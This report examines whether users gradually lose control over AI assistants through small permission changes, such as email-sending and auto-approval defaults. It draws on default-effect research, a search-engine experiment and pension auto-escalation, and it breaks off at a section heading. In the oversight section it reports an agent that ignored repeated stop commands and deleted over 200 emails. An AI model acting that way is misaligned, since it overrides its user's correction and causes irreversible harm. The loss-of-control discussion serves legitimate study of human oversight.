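# Incremental defaults and the gradual loss of user control to AI systems

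## The claim, and what would count as losing control

AI functions are now built into products that people already use for other purposes, such as email, office software, search, phones and programming tools. Settings largely determine what these functions may do without asking. Sometimes the provider changes these settings, and sometimes the user does by clicking a button. This report is about whether people can lose control over AI systems through small changes accepted one at a time, without ever making a decision they would recognise as giving up control.

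The user in this example is invented, but the product changes are real. In December 2025 a self-employed bookkeeper connects her Gmail account to Claude, the assistant of the AI company Anthropic. Claude can search her messages and answer questions about them, but it cannot create or modify an email, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. Later Claude gains the ability to draft replies. Until August 2026 these go to her drafts folder and she sends them herself, according to DragApp, a vendor of inbox software. Then Anthropic adds sending. Claude asks before sending each message by default, but Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that users can let it send without asking. After some weeks of approving replies that she never changes, the bookkeeper allows this for replies. Similar options are common. Anthropic's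 browser extension has "Always allow actions on this site", and the approval card in ChatGPT can include "Always allow", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

An update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from late October, new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would begin in Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. The bookkeeper does nothing, so the new default applies to her. Claude can now forward her mail and share files from her Google Drive without asking her, unless the check flags the action as risky. She can easily go back to approving actions herself. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* directs users who want to do so to Manual mode, or to the "Always ask" permission where a tool offers it, and warns that the check can miss risky actions.

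In under a year, the assistant has gone from reading her mail to sending it. Along the way she decided to connect the account and to let the assistant skip one kind of question. Neither decision was about whether it should answer clients, forward their papers and share her files unsupervised. Programmers went through a shorter version of the same sequence. In March 2026, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this setting "purposefully conservative". By mid-August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in Auto mode.

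### The claim and its terms

The claim is that a user gradually loses control over an AI system through steps that are each small, accepted and reversible, without anyone deciding on the total change. A user who does nothing when a default changes counts as accepting it. A step counts as reversible if the setting can be changed back, even if its consequences can't be undone. The bookkeeper can restore the approval question tomorrow, but she cannot recall a message that has gone out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes drafting an email as a reversible task and sending one as irreversible. The August change therefore took her from a reversible task to an irreversible one, but the setting didn't show this because it was itself easy to change back.

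The claim concerns a person who would approve each change but not their combined effect. If she would approve the combined effect too, she has delegated a lot and nothing has gone wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a parallel claim about companies and whole economies. It predicts that control will slip away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

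A default is the option that applies if the user does nothing. ChatGPT's permission levels run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and the default is "Allow low-risk actions" where no other policy applies. Defaults can also differ by place. Google leaves smart features in Workspace off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Embedded AI is an AI function built into a product that people already use for something else. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced AI summaries of email conversations for everyone at no cost, so people who had opened an account to send and receive mail got an AI function too. The bookkeeper's assistant is a separate tool that she connected to her Gmail account herself.

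Control here means a user's ability to know what an AI system is doing, to stop or change it, and to have it act within limits the user would choose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a person can be in control without controlling the AI at all, as long as she still achieves her goals. Two of the paper's observations also apply to the narrower definition. The first is that control exists at several levels, and a person can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, the bookkeeper no longer chooses the wording of her replies but may still choose which clients she works for. The second is that control is relative to a person or group, so a change that takes it from an employee may give it to her employer.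 A claim about loss of control therefore needs to specify who loses control, and over what.

Oversight is the checking and intervening through which a person exercises control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written with hospitals and other high-risk settings in mind, counts only deliberate activity by someone an organisation has designated and trained as an overseer. Nobody appointed or trained the bookkeeper, but she is still the only person in a position to oversee what goes out under her name.

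Erosion is a fall in control that users did not choose or would not endorse if asked. Endorsement is hard to establish because the erosion itself may shape how users answer. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement to a system may be content with that. Users' answers are therefore evidence about erosion, but they need support from evidence about what users still notice and can still do.

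The question matters in the long run because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues, people could lose influence over their own society through incremental advances in AI, with no sudden takeover. Everyday settings are one place where this might first show. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces, such a loss may go undetected until people have already ceded authority. If the same is true in everyday settings, waiting for a visible crisis is a poor way to look for the loss.

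### Settings, attention and the ability to take over

Control has three requirements, which can come apart.

Settings determine what the system may do without asking and which data it can reach. They are the easiest part of control to observe, since the product records them. Users do not always control them. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, the owner of an organisation's account can set an action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override a restriction.

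Attention means looking at what the system does closely enough to notice something wrong. A permission prompt, in which an AI agent asks for approval before taking a single action, gives the user a chance to pay attention but cannot make them do so. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, holds that a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if nothing can happen without their approval. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly concludes, from research on user agency, that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over what it then does. How much attention is enough remains an open question. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats review as necessary for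 continuous control, but also aims to spare users detailed monitoring and routine intervention, because excessive distrust wastes effort and makes people and machines work together less well.

The ability to take over covers stopping the system, undoing what it did and doing the task oneself. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices soon enough to influence the system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who was paying attention but could not intervene in time. An alignment director at Meta was watching when an agent called OpenClaw began to delete her Gmail inbox. Her repeated stop commands had no effect, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Taking over also requires skill. A bookkeeper who has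 let an assistant write to late payers for two years may be able to switch it off easily but then do the job badly herself.

Researchers on professional oversight use a finer test. In the version in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), effective overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job well. Settings and a working stop button provide only the means to intervene. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that poor working conditions may wear down motivation and attention, so an overseer can lose control even if no setting changes.

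### Three rival accounts

That assistants now do more and ask less is common ground. Three accounts explain it without erosion.

(a) *Warranted delegation.* On this account, users hand over a task because the system has proved reliable at it, and they keep the ability to take it back. The bookkeeper had approved weeks of replies without changing one, so reading every further reply would have taken time for little benefit. Tomašev and colleagues call the underlying skill trust calibration, which means matching the delegator's trust to what the system can do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends accepting an AI's recommendations by default on similar terms, but only where the AI has demonstrated reliability and a human can overrule it. The most testable condition comes from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), under which authority should expand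 or contract as the evidence changes, since a grant can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed. If a user's settings only ever loosen, either the assistant is unusually good or the user has stopped checking it. Scope also matters, because the bookkeeper's evidence concerned only routine replies, while the October default covered forwarding and file sharing.

(b) *The form of oversight changes.* The user oversees as much as before, but in a different role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can be a real overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* goes further and places the overseer outside the ordinary chain of decisions, ready to step in. Anthropic defends its new default on related grounds, arguing that people had come to approve prompts by habit, so an automated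 check would stop more dangerous commands than they did.

That defence may well be right about danger, but it may not cover every part of control. A reply that offers a client a discount is harmless by any general standard, but the bookkeeper might never have offered it. An automated check for destructive or irreversible actions isn't designed to stop it. This account holds only if she can catch such actions somewhere else, such as the Sent folder, and looks there.

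(c) On this account, control was lost through *a discrete decision*, made on a particular date for many people at once. Providers set defaults and employers lock permissions; states can require or forbid either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and need not treat it as a by-product of capability. If this account is correct, the user's habits matter much less than the claim supposes, and remedies belong with whoever made the decision. The account overlaps with the claim, because one decision at Anthropic was also one more small step in the bookkeeper's loss of control. The claim adds something only where her total loss is greater than any single decision caused, because of her own clicks, the defaults of several products and the checking she has stopped doing.

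### What each account predicts

Four kinds of observation can help decide between these accounts. Researchers can track users' settings over time. They can measure the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer blocks, by using a seeded test, which inserts a known error or danger to see whether the reviewer notices. They can also measure the reversal rate, which is the share of users who have accepted a step and undo it in a given period. Finally, they can learn users' own preferences through active choice, which requires users to pick an option with none preselected. The mismatch rate is the share of users whose pick differs from their current setting.

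| Account | Settings | Catch rate | Reversal rate | Answers when asked to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion through small steps | Loosen by stages and seldom tighten | Falls as steps accumulate, with no other check making up the loss | Low, even after a visible mistake | Many users pick tighter limits than they have |
| (a) Warranted delegation | Loosen where the system has proved reliable, tighten where it fails | Holds where mistakes are costly; may fall on routine work | Low in quiet periods, higher after a mistake | Most users pick the setting they have |
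| (b) Changed form of oversight | Loosen while logs, alerts or automated checks take over from prompts | Holds or rises for the user and the checks together | Low, though users can step in when they try | Most users pick the new arrangement once they understand it |
| (c) Discrete decision | Jump on one date for everyone under the same provider, employer or state | Shifts at that date and stays level between decisions | Near zero where an administrator has locked the setting; otherwise highest just after the change | Preferences stay put while the setting moves, so mismatch appears at once |

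Settings are the easiest of these observations to collect but the least informative, because loosened settings are consistent with every row of the table. A low reversal rate is nearly as ambiguous, since users may not switch back because they are satisfied or because they have forgotten that the setting exists. What users do after a visible mistake is more informative, because they should delegate less if their delegation was warranted, while most will not if their control has eroded.

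Catch rates are mainly evidence about account (b), and only if the seeded errors include things this particular user would object to as well as things that would alarm anyone. For mismatch, the date it appears should be recorded because timing helps identify the cause. A decision is the more likely cause if the mismatch appears overnight among all of one provider's customers, while erosion is more likely if it grows over months of use and the default hasn't changed.

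Several accounts may apply to the same person. The bookkeeper's waiver for replies looks like warranted delegation, and the October change looks like a provider's decision. Whether she has also suffered erosion depends on facts that her settings don't show, such as whether she still opens the Sent folder in the evening and what she would say if shown the full list of what her assistant may now do.

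## Why people keep a default, and how many do

When Auto mode became the default, the bookkeeper did nothing, so the new setting became hers. She may not have noticed the change, or she may have noticed it and found the old setting too much trouble to restore. She may also have assumed that Anthropic had chosen sensibly. The reason matters for control, because a measure that helps people who keep a default for one reason may do nothing for people who keep it for another.

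### Five reasons for staying

Changing a default takes effort, because the user has to find the right menu, read the options and confirm a choice. If effort is why people keep a default, nearly everyone who wants something else should switch when it takes one click, and the default effect should shrink towards zero. Whoever sets the default can also make it harder to change. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement, as Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis of default experiments.

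Inattentive people don't think about switching, so making it easier has no effect on them, although a screen that interrupts them and requires an answer might. Being hurried may work in a similar way. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) ran four experiments in which people decided whether to donate to a charity or service organisation. The default made a clear difference when people decided quickly (some had only two seconds) and little or none when they took longer. This was true even for participants who didn't know their time was limited. Two earlier studies had found that time made no difference, but even the quick deciders in those studies took about 20 seconds. Someone who has opened an app to do something else probably spends closer to two seconds than 20 on a notice about a changed setting.

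People may also read a default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knew what most users need. Making it easier to switch won't change their choice, because they are keeping the default on purpose, but a reason to distrust its designers could. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice. White and colleagues include a case in which sceptical consumers turned away from the default settings for products such as computers.

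Attachment to what one already has is harder to observe. People tend to judge alternatives as gains or losses relative to their current position, and to give the losses more weight. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, labelling a policy "the status quo" was enough to make it more attractive. Making it easier to switch should change few of these people's choices, since they have already looked at the alternative and leaving feels like a loss. For a user of Auto mode, going back to approval questions means giving up speed that someone who had always approved each action might not miss.

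Finally, people may never have tried the alternative. Economists use the term "experience good" for a product that people can judge only by using it. People who underrate an alternative they have never used will keep the default until they try it, even when switching is free and someone asks them directly. A programmer whose sessions have always started in Auto mode cannot know how many commands she would have refused.

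### The size of the effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from 73,675 participants, more than half of whom were in a single study. Each set compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version, in which the option applied unless people declined it. The pooled effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The estimate fell to 0.63 when the researchers allowed for the likelihood that results from the same article resemble one another.

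In the 38 sets of results that concerned a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised its share by an average of 27 percentage points. If half of people accept something when they have to opt in, a rise of that size means that about 77% accept it when they have to opt out. The same effect size can produce a larger or smaller rise in percentage points, depending on the starting share. By the formula the meta-analysis used for yes-or-no choices, a d of 0.68 could be a rise from 33% to 67% or from 5% to 29%.

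The effect also varies widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation. White and colleagues describe one reversal, in which 75% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in and only 52% when they had to opt out. They suspect that longer deliberation explains such cases, but their own list of decisions only partly supports this. All three quick decisions show a default effect, and so do two of the seven slow ones, including enrolment in a retirement plan.

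To find out which mechanisms matter, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design suggested advice, attachment or effort. Defaults had larger effects in studies that the coders rated higher on advice or attachment. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch and none included a hurdle comparable to Chile's notary requirement.

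The meta-analysis left out active choice, in which people must choose without a default. Its 27-point average therefore measures the difference between two opposite defaults, not which one comes closer to what people would pick for themselves. For user control, that second comparison matters more than the average. An organ donation experiment that White and colleagues describe includes it. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. With donation as the default, 82% agreed, an increase of 3 points. With non-donation as the default, 42% agreed, a decrease of 37 points.

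### Whether the published effects are inflated

Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so an average of published effects may be too high. The dispute over this bias concerns nudges in general, of which defaults are one type. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 nudge effects and reported an average d of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of publication bias, and the average dropped to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got -0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) reports that a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses found a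 small positive average, which also became indistinguishable from zero after correction.

Comparing journal results with a complete record of trials avoids some of the statistical argument. DellaVigna and Linos obtained such a record from two nudge units, teams that test nudges in practice. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials. The smaller effect was still statistically reliable.

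Critics of the corrections object to the averaging itself. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the largest food effect in the data came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when the staff served them more. They see no sense in averaging that effect with the effect of a vegetarian menu's layout. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds a statistical objection. Positive results make up 91% of the published estimates. The corrected average is near zero only because the models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, which requires many negative results that nobody published. In the same models, the positive effects average between 0.26 and 0.44. The positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive average, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem, but it does show that an average near zero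 is compatible with many nudges having real effects.

The evidence on defaults in particular is thinner. Maier and colleagues separately analysed a category that combines defaults with other changes to how options are arranged. The average effect in that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but they cite only the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so they add no independent support. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives a separate estimate of 0.58 for defaults, but it is based on 14 effects and the interval runs from 0.17 to 1.00.

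Jachimowicz and colleagues had tested for publication bias themselves and found, if anything, that studies with large effects were missing. A procedure that fills in apparently missing studies added eight and raised the average effect to 0.80. They advise caution about these tests because the results vary so much. Still, Simmons and colleagues offer a plausible reason why large effects might be missing. They suggest that researchers may not bother to test defaults whose effects everyone already knows.

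This evidence makes it very likely that defaults change what many people end up with. The 27-point figure comes from published experiments. It may be too high for an ordinary product setting, and it is not a forecast for any particular one.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

Most default experiments record only one decision. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed people for two months after a default changed, in an experiment designed to separate several of the reasons people keep a default. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept the extension to the end. Of these, 96% had been using Google for most of their searches.

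The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default, and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions about it | 40% |
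| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |

Only 1.2% of the Active Choice group, about two people out of 149, chose Bing when asked directly and given an easy way to switch. Effort and inattention therefore can't explain much of Google's share among these users. Among the few participants who had been using Bing, 14% moved to Google when asked, so a larger share of them had not been using the search engine they preferred.

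Of the people in the Switch Bonus group who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when the researchers then asked them to choose a search engine with no money at stake. Their opinion of Bing's quality had risen by more than half a standard deviation. In a later survey, 66% of those who had chosen to stay said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Getting used to Bing could mean attachment as easily as learning, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

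Many people also cared little which search engine they used. A payment of $1 brought Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks, while $25 brought it only to 74%. For some participants, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Those users rated Bing lower, but the researchers detected no significant fall in how much they used it. People who keep a product after it gets worse may not think the difference is worth acting on.

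The Default Change group most closely resembles users whose provider has changed a setting. Of its 136 members, 81% accepted the $10. After the two days, the researchers gave them no further instructions or incentives about which search engine to use. Among those who had accepted, Bing's share of searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. The researchers then asked a random sample of those still using Bing why they had stayed. Of these, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

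If those answers hold for everyone who stayed, about 19 of every 100 people who accepted the offer were still using a search engine after two months because they had not got round to leaving it. This rough estimate of the mismatch a single default can cause treats shares of searches as shares of people. The two should be close, since most participants used one search engine almost exclusively.

### How fast people went back

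The same figures show that the rate at which people switched back slowed over time. In the first week Bing's share fell from 100% to 66%, so 34% switched back. In the second week it fell from 66% to 60%, so 9% of those remaining did. The fall from 60% to 46% took about six more weeks, an average of roughly 4% a week. The rate may have been higher early in those six weeks and almost zero later, because Bing's share in the Default Change group as a whole had settled after four weeks.

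The rate at which people leave a default would fall over time even if nobody's feelings about it changed, because the attentive people who want to leave go first. Some people also grow more content with the default. In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to their data, 34% of users never think about their search engine (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%). Each of the others has an 82% chance of thinking about it in any two weeks, or about 58% in any one week.

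As a simplified example, suppose that 46 of 100 people who switched will never go back, either because they like Bing or because they never think about it. The other 54 want Google, and each has a 58% chance every week of noticing and returning.

| Period | Observed share on Bing at the end | Observed weekly rate of return | Calculated share on Bing | Calculated weekly rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
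| Week 1 | 66% | 34% | 69% | 31% |
| Week 2 | 60% | 9% | 56% | 19% |
| Weeks 3 to 8 | 46% | 4% | 46% | 3% |

In this calculation, the rate at which people switch back falls from 31% to 3% even though nobody changes their mind or becomes less attentive. The observed rate drops more sharply in the second week, so sorting is not the whole explanation. The end of the paid period may have reminded people to switch back during the first week, and some may have come to like Bing.

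Timing is therefore critical when measuring reversal rates. A company that checked two months after changing a default would find hardly anyone switching back, and might take this as approval. But in this experiment, more of the people still using Bing at that point said they had stayed because of forgetting or effort than because they preferred it.

### Why the same inattention can be harmless or costly

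The researchers also use the model to estimate the cost of the effort of switching, which they put at less than half a cent per two weeks. They infer this from how little the Active Choice group differed from the control group. The estimate is fragile because so few people in either group wanted to switch, and all participants in the Active Choice group had instructions in front of them. The cost could be much higher for a setting that takes ten minutes to find.

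Their evidence for inattention comes mainly from another comparison. The Default Change group ended with far more people on Bing than the Switch Bonus group, although it had been paid for only two days instead of two weeks. The main difference was that nobody asked the Default Change group to choose again. Part of the gap arises because more people accepted the shorter offer, but among those who accepted, 46% of the Default Change group ended on Bing, compared with 35% of the Switch Bonus group.

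Inattention does more harm when more users would prefer the alternative. If a share φ of users never pays attention, and a share W of all users would prefer the alternative, then φ × W of all users are stuck with a default they don't want. With Google as the default in Chrome, the model puts W at about 3% for users who have never tried Bing, so inattention leaves about 1% of them stuck (0.34 × 0.03). If Bing were the default, 82% of Chrome users would still prefer Google after trying it, and the same share of inattentive users would leave 28% stuck (0.34 × 0.82).

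Allcott and colleagues simulated this second case for the whole US desktop market. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points and leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year. A choice screen at installation would do almost no harm but would lower Google's share by only 1.3 points. They also simulated making Bing the default for two weeks and then requiring everyone to choose. This would lower Google's share by 15 points and leave users no worse off on average. The trial lets people learn about Bing, and the delayed choice prompts those who would otherwise have stayed with it by accident to switch back.

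With AI permissions, the delay would create a risk that it doesn't create in web search. Two weeks of mediocre search results do no lasting damage, but an assistant that is allowed to send email for two weeks before anyone asks the user can send messages that she cannot take back.

### What a single default can do to control

A default immediately sets the limits on a system's actions for everyone who doesn't think about them. Few users lose anything if it matches what most of them want, but if it doesn't, a sizeable minority may spend months with limits they would not have chosen, even where switching is easy. A permissive default for an AI agent also gives users fewer occasions to pay attention, because the agent stops asking for approval, and new users may never experience those requests.

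A default has much less effect on people who know what they want. About three-quarters of the people in the experiment who went back to Google within two months had done so within two weeks. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), reviewing research on nudges, similarly concludes that their effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. The bookkeeper would probably have restored her approval questions quickly if she had noticed the change and had firm views about who sends her email.

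It is uncertain whether AI users would behave like these search users. The participants were younger and better educated than the US population, and they took surveys for money. They had also changed the setting themselves and saw the result every time they searched. A user whose provider loosens a permission has neither advantage, so a larger share could well fail to notice. But an assistant that sends the wrong email gives its user a stronger reason to check the settings than a search page does.

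The default effect alone should not be treated as evidence of gradual erosion, because of how it changes over time. After a single change of default, people's settings jumped and then partly recovered as attentive people switched back. This is the pattern to expect from a one-time decision by a provider. A gradual loss would require further changes that arrive before people have recovered from the last one, or that repeatedly affect the same people. In the model by Allcott and colleagues, the inattentive third never pays attention, so the same people would go along with every later default. Their experiment changed the default only once, so it could not test this.

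## What happens when defaults advance in steps

Workplace pensions in the United States are the closest measured case of a default that advances in steps. Many employers enrol new staff in a 401(k), a retirement account that the employer sponsors and usually pays into, and put part of their pay into it unless they opt out. Auto-escalation then raises that share on set dates, also unless they opt out. In plans run by the fund manager Vanguard, the most common design in 2015 started at 3% of pay and added one percentage point a year up to a cap of 10% (Proctor and Young, 2021, *Automatic escalation and DC saving rates*). On a salary of $48,000, each step takes another $40 a month before tax. Nobody asks employees to agree to the full 10% at the start, so these plans are a test of whether people go along with a series of small changes.

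The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler devised automatic escalation of retirement contributions in the late 1990s for volunteers, who signed up in advance for future increases. At the first company to try it, most of those who signed up stayed through four increases. Employers then began to make escalation the default. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported in 2013 that this raised take-up from about 25% to about 85%, and later estimates of the policy's effect built on that figure.

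Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Smaller than We Thought* that the data behind the 85% figure ended in 2005, and most of the plans had scheduled their first increase for 2006. The figure therefore mostly counted people who had not opted out of an increase that was still to come. In the only plan that had reached its first increase, just 9% of members had opted out, so there was little sign at the time that others would.

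### How many people took each step

Choi and colleagues checked whether each employee's saving rate rose by one percentage point in the month it was due to. Across 21 plans, an average of 43% of employees took the first step, 36% the second and 29% the third. An employee could skip one step and still count as accepting the next, so at most 29% of those present at the third date had taken all three.

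Some of the others were already saving at or above the cap, so they had no increase to accept. Among employees below it, acceptance was 54%, 48% and 39%. Acceptance also varied between plans, from 14% to 87% at the first date, so the average is a poor guide to any single employer.

Other schemes give different figures.

| Scheme | Share who went along | What a person gave up by refusing |
|---|---|---|
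| 21 US plans studied by Choi and colleagues | 43%, 36% and 29% at the first three dates | The extra saving, and any employer money that would have matched it |
| Vanguard's US plans | 63%, 63% and 60% after one, two and three years | The same |
| OregonSaves, a state scheme | 53% in 2019 and 43% in 2020, for two groups at their first step | The extra saving only |
| UK workplace pensions | No significant rise in opting out as the minimum went from 2% to 8% | The whole pension contribution, including the employer's part |

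The Vanguard figures come from a separate study that Choi and colleagues cite. They also cite an acceptance rate of 47% for OregonSaves, which enrols workers whose employers offer no pension. But the August 2021 version of their source, *Optimal Default Retirement Savings* (Zhong, 2021), gives 47% as the share who opted out of the increase. Zhong followed 13,389 workers who were saving at the 5% default in December 2018. Within three months of the rise to 6%, 6,246 of them had chosen a lower rate, and some had stopped saving altogether. A year later, 57% of a new group (15,747 of 27,846) did the same.

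Whichever version is right, about half refused. All the workers in Zhong's sample had accepted the original default, and a month before the increase, none had opted out of the increase. A survey then would have recorded 100% acceptance. Many people evidently decide about a step only when it takes effect, a stage the early studies could hardly observe.

### Visibility and the price of refusing

Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their plans may have noticed each escalation date more than Vanguard's customers did. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the notices people received. The software's design may also matter. When a Vanguard customer changes her saving rate, she must say on the same screen whether she wants automatic increases, and her previous answer is preselected. If that answer was yes, the increases continue unless she changes it. Two other administrators,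 Voya and Empower, stop the increases for anyone who changes her rate.

Vanguard's records show that people can override a default saving rate and still keep the automatic annual increase. Proctor and Young tracked employees who joined in 2015 and were still with the same employer five years later. Of these, 54% still had the standard annual increase, 27% had reached the cap and 9% had dropped the increase. Yet most participants had at some point moved off the saving rate that the default would have given them. Their settings alone would make these people look more passive than their saving rates do.

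People who dropped the increase tended to do so at the same few saving rates, regardless of the year. The most common was 6%, which is also where employers most often stop matching contributions. Smaller peaks came at 10% and 15%, both common caps. People seem to have stopped more because they reached a rate that meant something to them than because they had gone through a certain number of steps.

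Workers in Oregon had the least to lose by refusing an increase. The scheme has no employer contributions, so a worker who refused gave up only her own extra saving. Participants also had little to spare. Zhong estimates their median income at $1,800 a month, so even a step of $18 a month was noticeable. In *Auto-Enrollment Retirement Plans for the People*, Chalmers, Mitchell and colleagues found that people most often left the scheme because they couldn't afford to save, and they judge that those who left often had rational grounds.

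In the UK, refusing an increase was much more expensive. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Automatic Enrolment Evaluation Report 2018* (2018), the minimum total pension contribution rose from 2% of a band of earnings to 5% in April 2018 and to 8% in April 2019. The employer's part rose from 1% to 2% to 3%. Because the default was also the lowest contribution the rules allowed, a saver who did not want the increase could only leave the scheme and give up her employer's contributions.

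Financial incentives don't fully explain why so few workers left. A worker's minimum contribution rose from 1% to 3% to 5%, so leaving let her keep five times as much pay as before, while the employer contribution she lost only tripled. Inattention, attachment to the pension and a belief that the government had set a sensible rate could each have kept people in.

British pension data also allow a rough comparison between savers who reached a contribution rate in steps and those who started at it. *Positive reaction from savers to automatic enrolment increase*, a report from the PLSA, the pension industry's trade body, describes only a small rise in the share of savers who stopped contributing after the April 2018 increase, and some of those had changed jobs. New joiners reacted more strongly to higher rates. Pensions Expert, a trade publication, reports that 9% of people first enrolled at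 8% opted out, compared with 6% of those first enrolled at 5%. This fits the idea that people accept a rate more readily if they reach it in steps. The comparison is weak, though, because the existing savers had already passed up one chance to leave, and the difference among new joiners is only three percentage points.

Opt-outs among new savers have since reached 11–12%, while the minimum contribution has stayed at 8%, according to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*. The government says the pandemic and the cost of living may be reasons. Acceptance of a default can evidently fall when people's circumstances change, even if the default doesn't.

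### When people outside the default catch up

A default that most people accept may still have little long-run effect if people without it reach similar outcomes. Choi and colleagues compared 55,937 employees hired in the year before nine firms introduced automatic policies with 62,430 hired in the year after. Two of these firms added auto-escalation to a plan that already enrolled people automatically. The table shows how the estimated effect on saving at those two firms shrinks as the assumptions become more realistic.

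| Basis of the estimate | Rise in saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| First-year behaviour, assuming 85% accept | 1.8 points |
| First-year behaviour, with the acceptance actually observed | 0.8 points |
| Five years of behaviour | 0.7 points |
| Also counting employer money that leavers forfeit | 0.6 points |
| Also counting withdrawals when people leave | 0.2 points |

The last two reductions are specific to pensions, while the others are relevant to defaults generally. Replacing the assumed acceptance rate with the real one removes more than half of the original estimate. Employees without auto-escalation also raised their own saving at a similar pace, and Choi and colleagues conclude that most of those who accepted the automatic increases would have saved more anyway. These numbers come from only two firms, so the exact sizes could easily differ elsewhere.

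Evidence on automatic enrolment, the initial default, is broader. Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) uses data from more than 100 US plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment clearly raised participation and contributions after 12 months, but by 36 months the gain in savings was modest because people who had not been automatically enrolled had caught up. Savings were still more equal among those enrolled automatically. Choukhmane's model reproduces this pattern by assuming that changing one's saving choice costs about $250, which is enough to make people delay the change for a while but small compared with the sums at stake over a career.

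In the automatic enrolment firms that Choi and colleagues studied, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their saving rate at least twice since their fourth month, and about a third had changed it at least three times. This is evidence against the idea that users accept whatever default they are given.

For AI permissions, catching up would mean that programmers who start with approval prompts and those who start in Auto mode have the same settings three years later. The provider's default would then have affected only how soon they reached those settings. That would weaken the claim that users lose control through a single decision by the provider, but it would not show whether users had judged the agent reliable or tired of the prompts. Catching up also repairs less here than it does in saving, because a late saver can make up the shortfall but a user cannot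 take back emails the agent has already sent.

### Whether a small yes leads to a larger one

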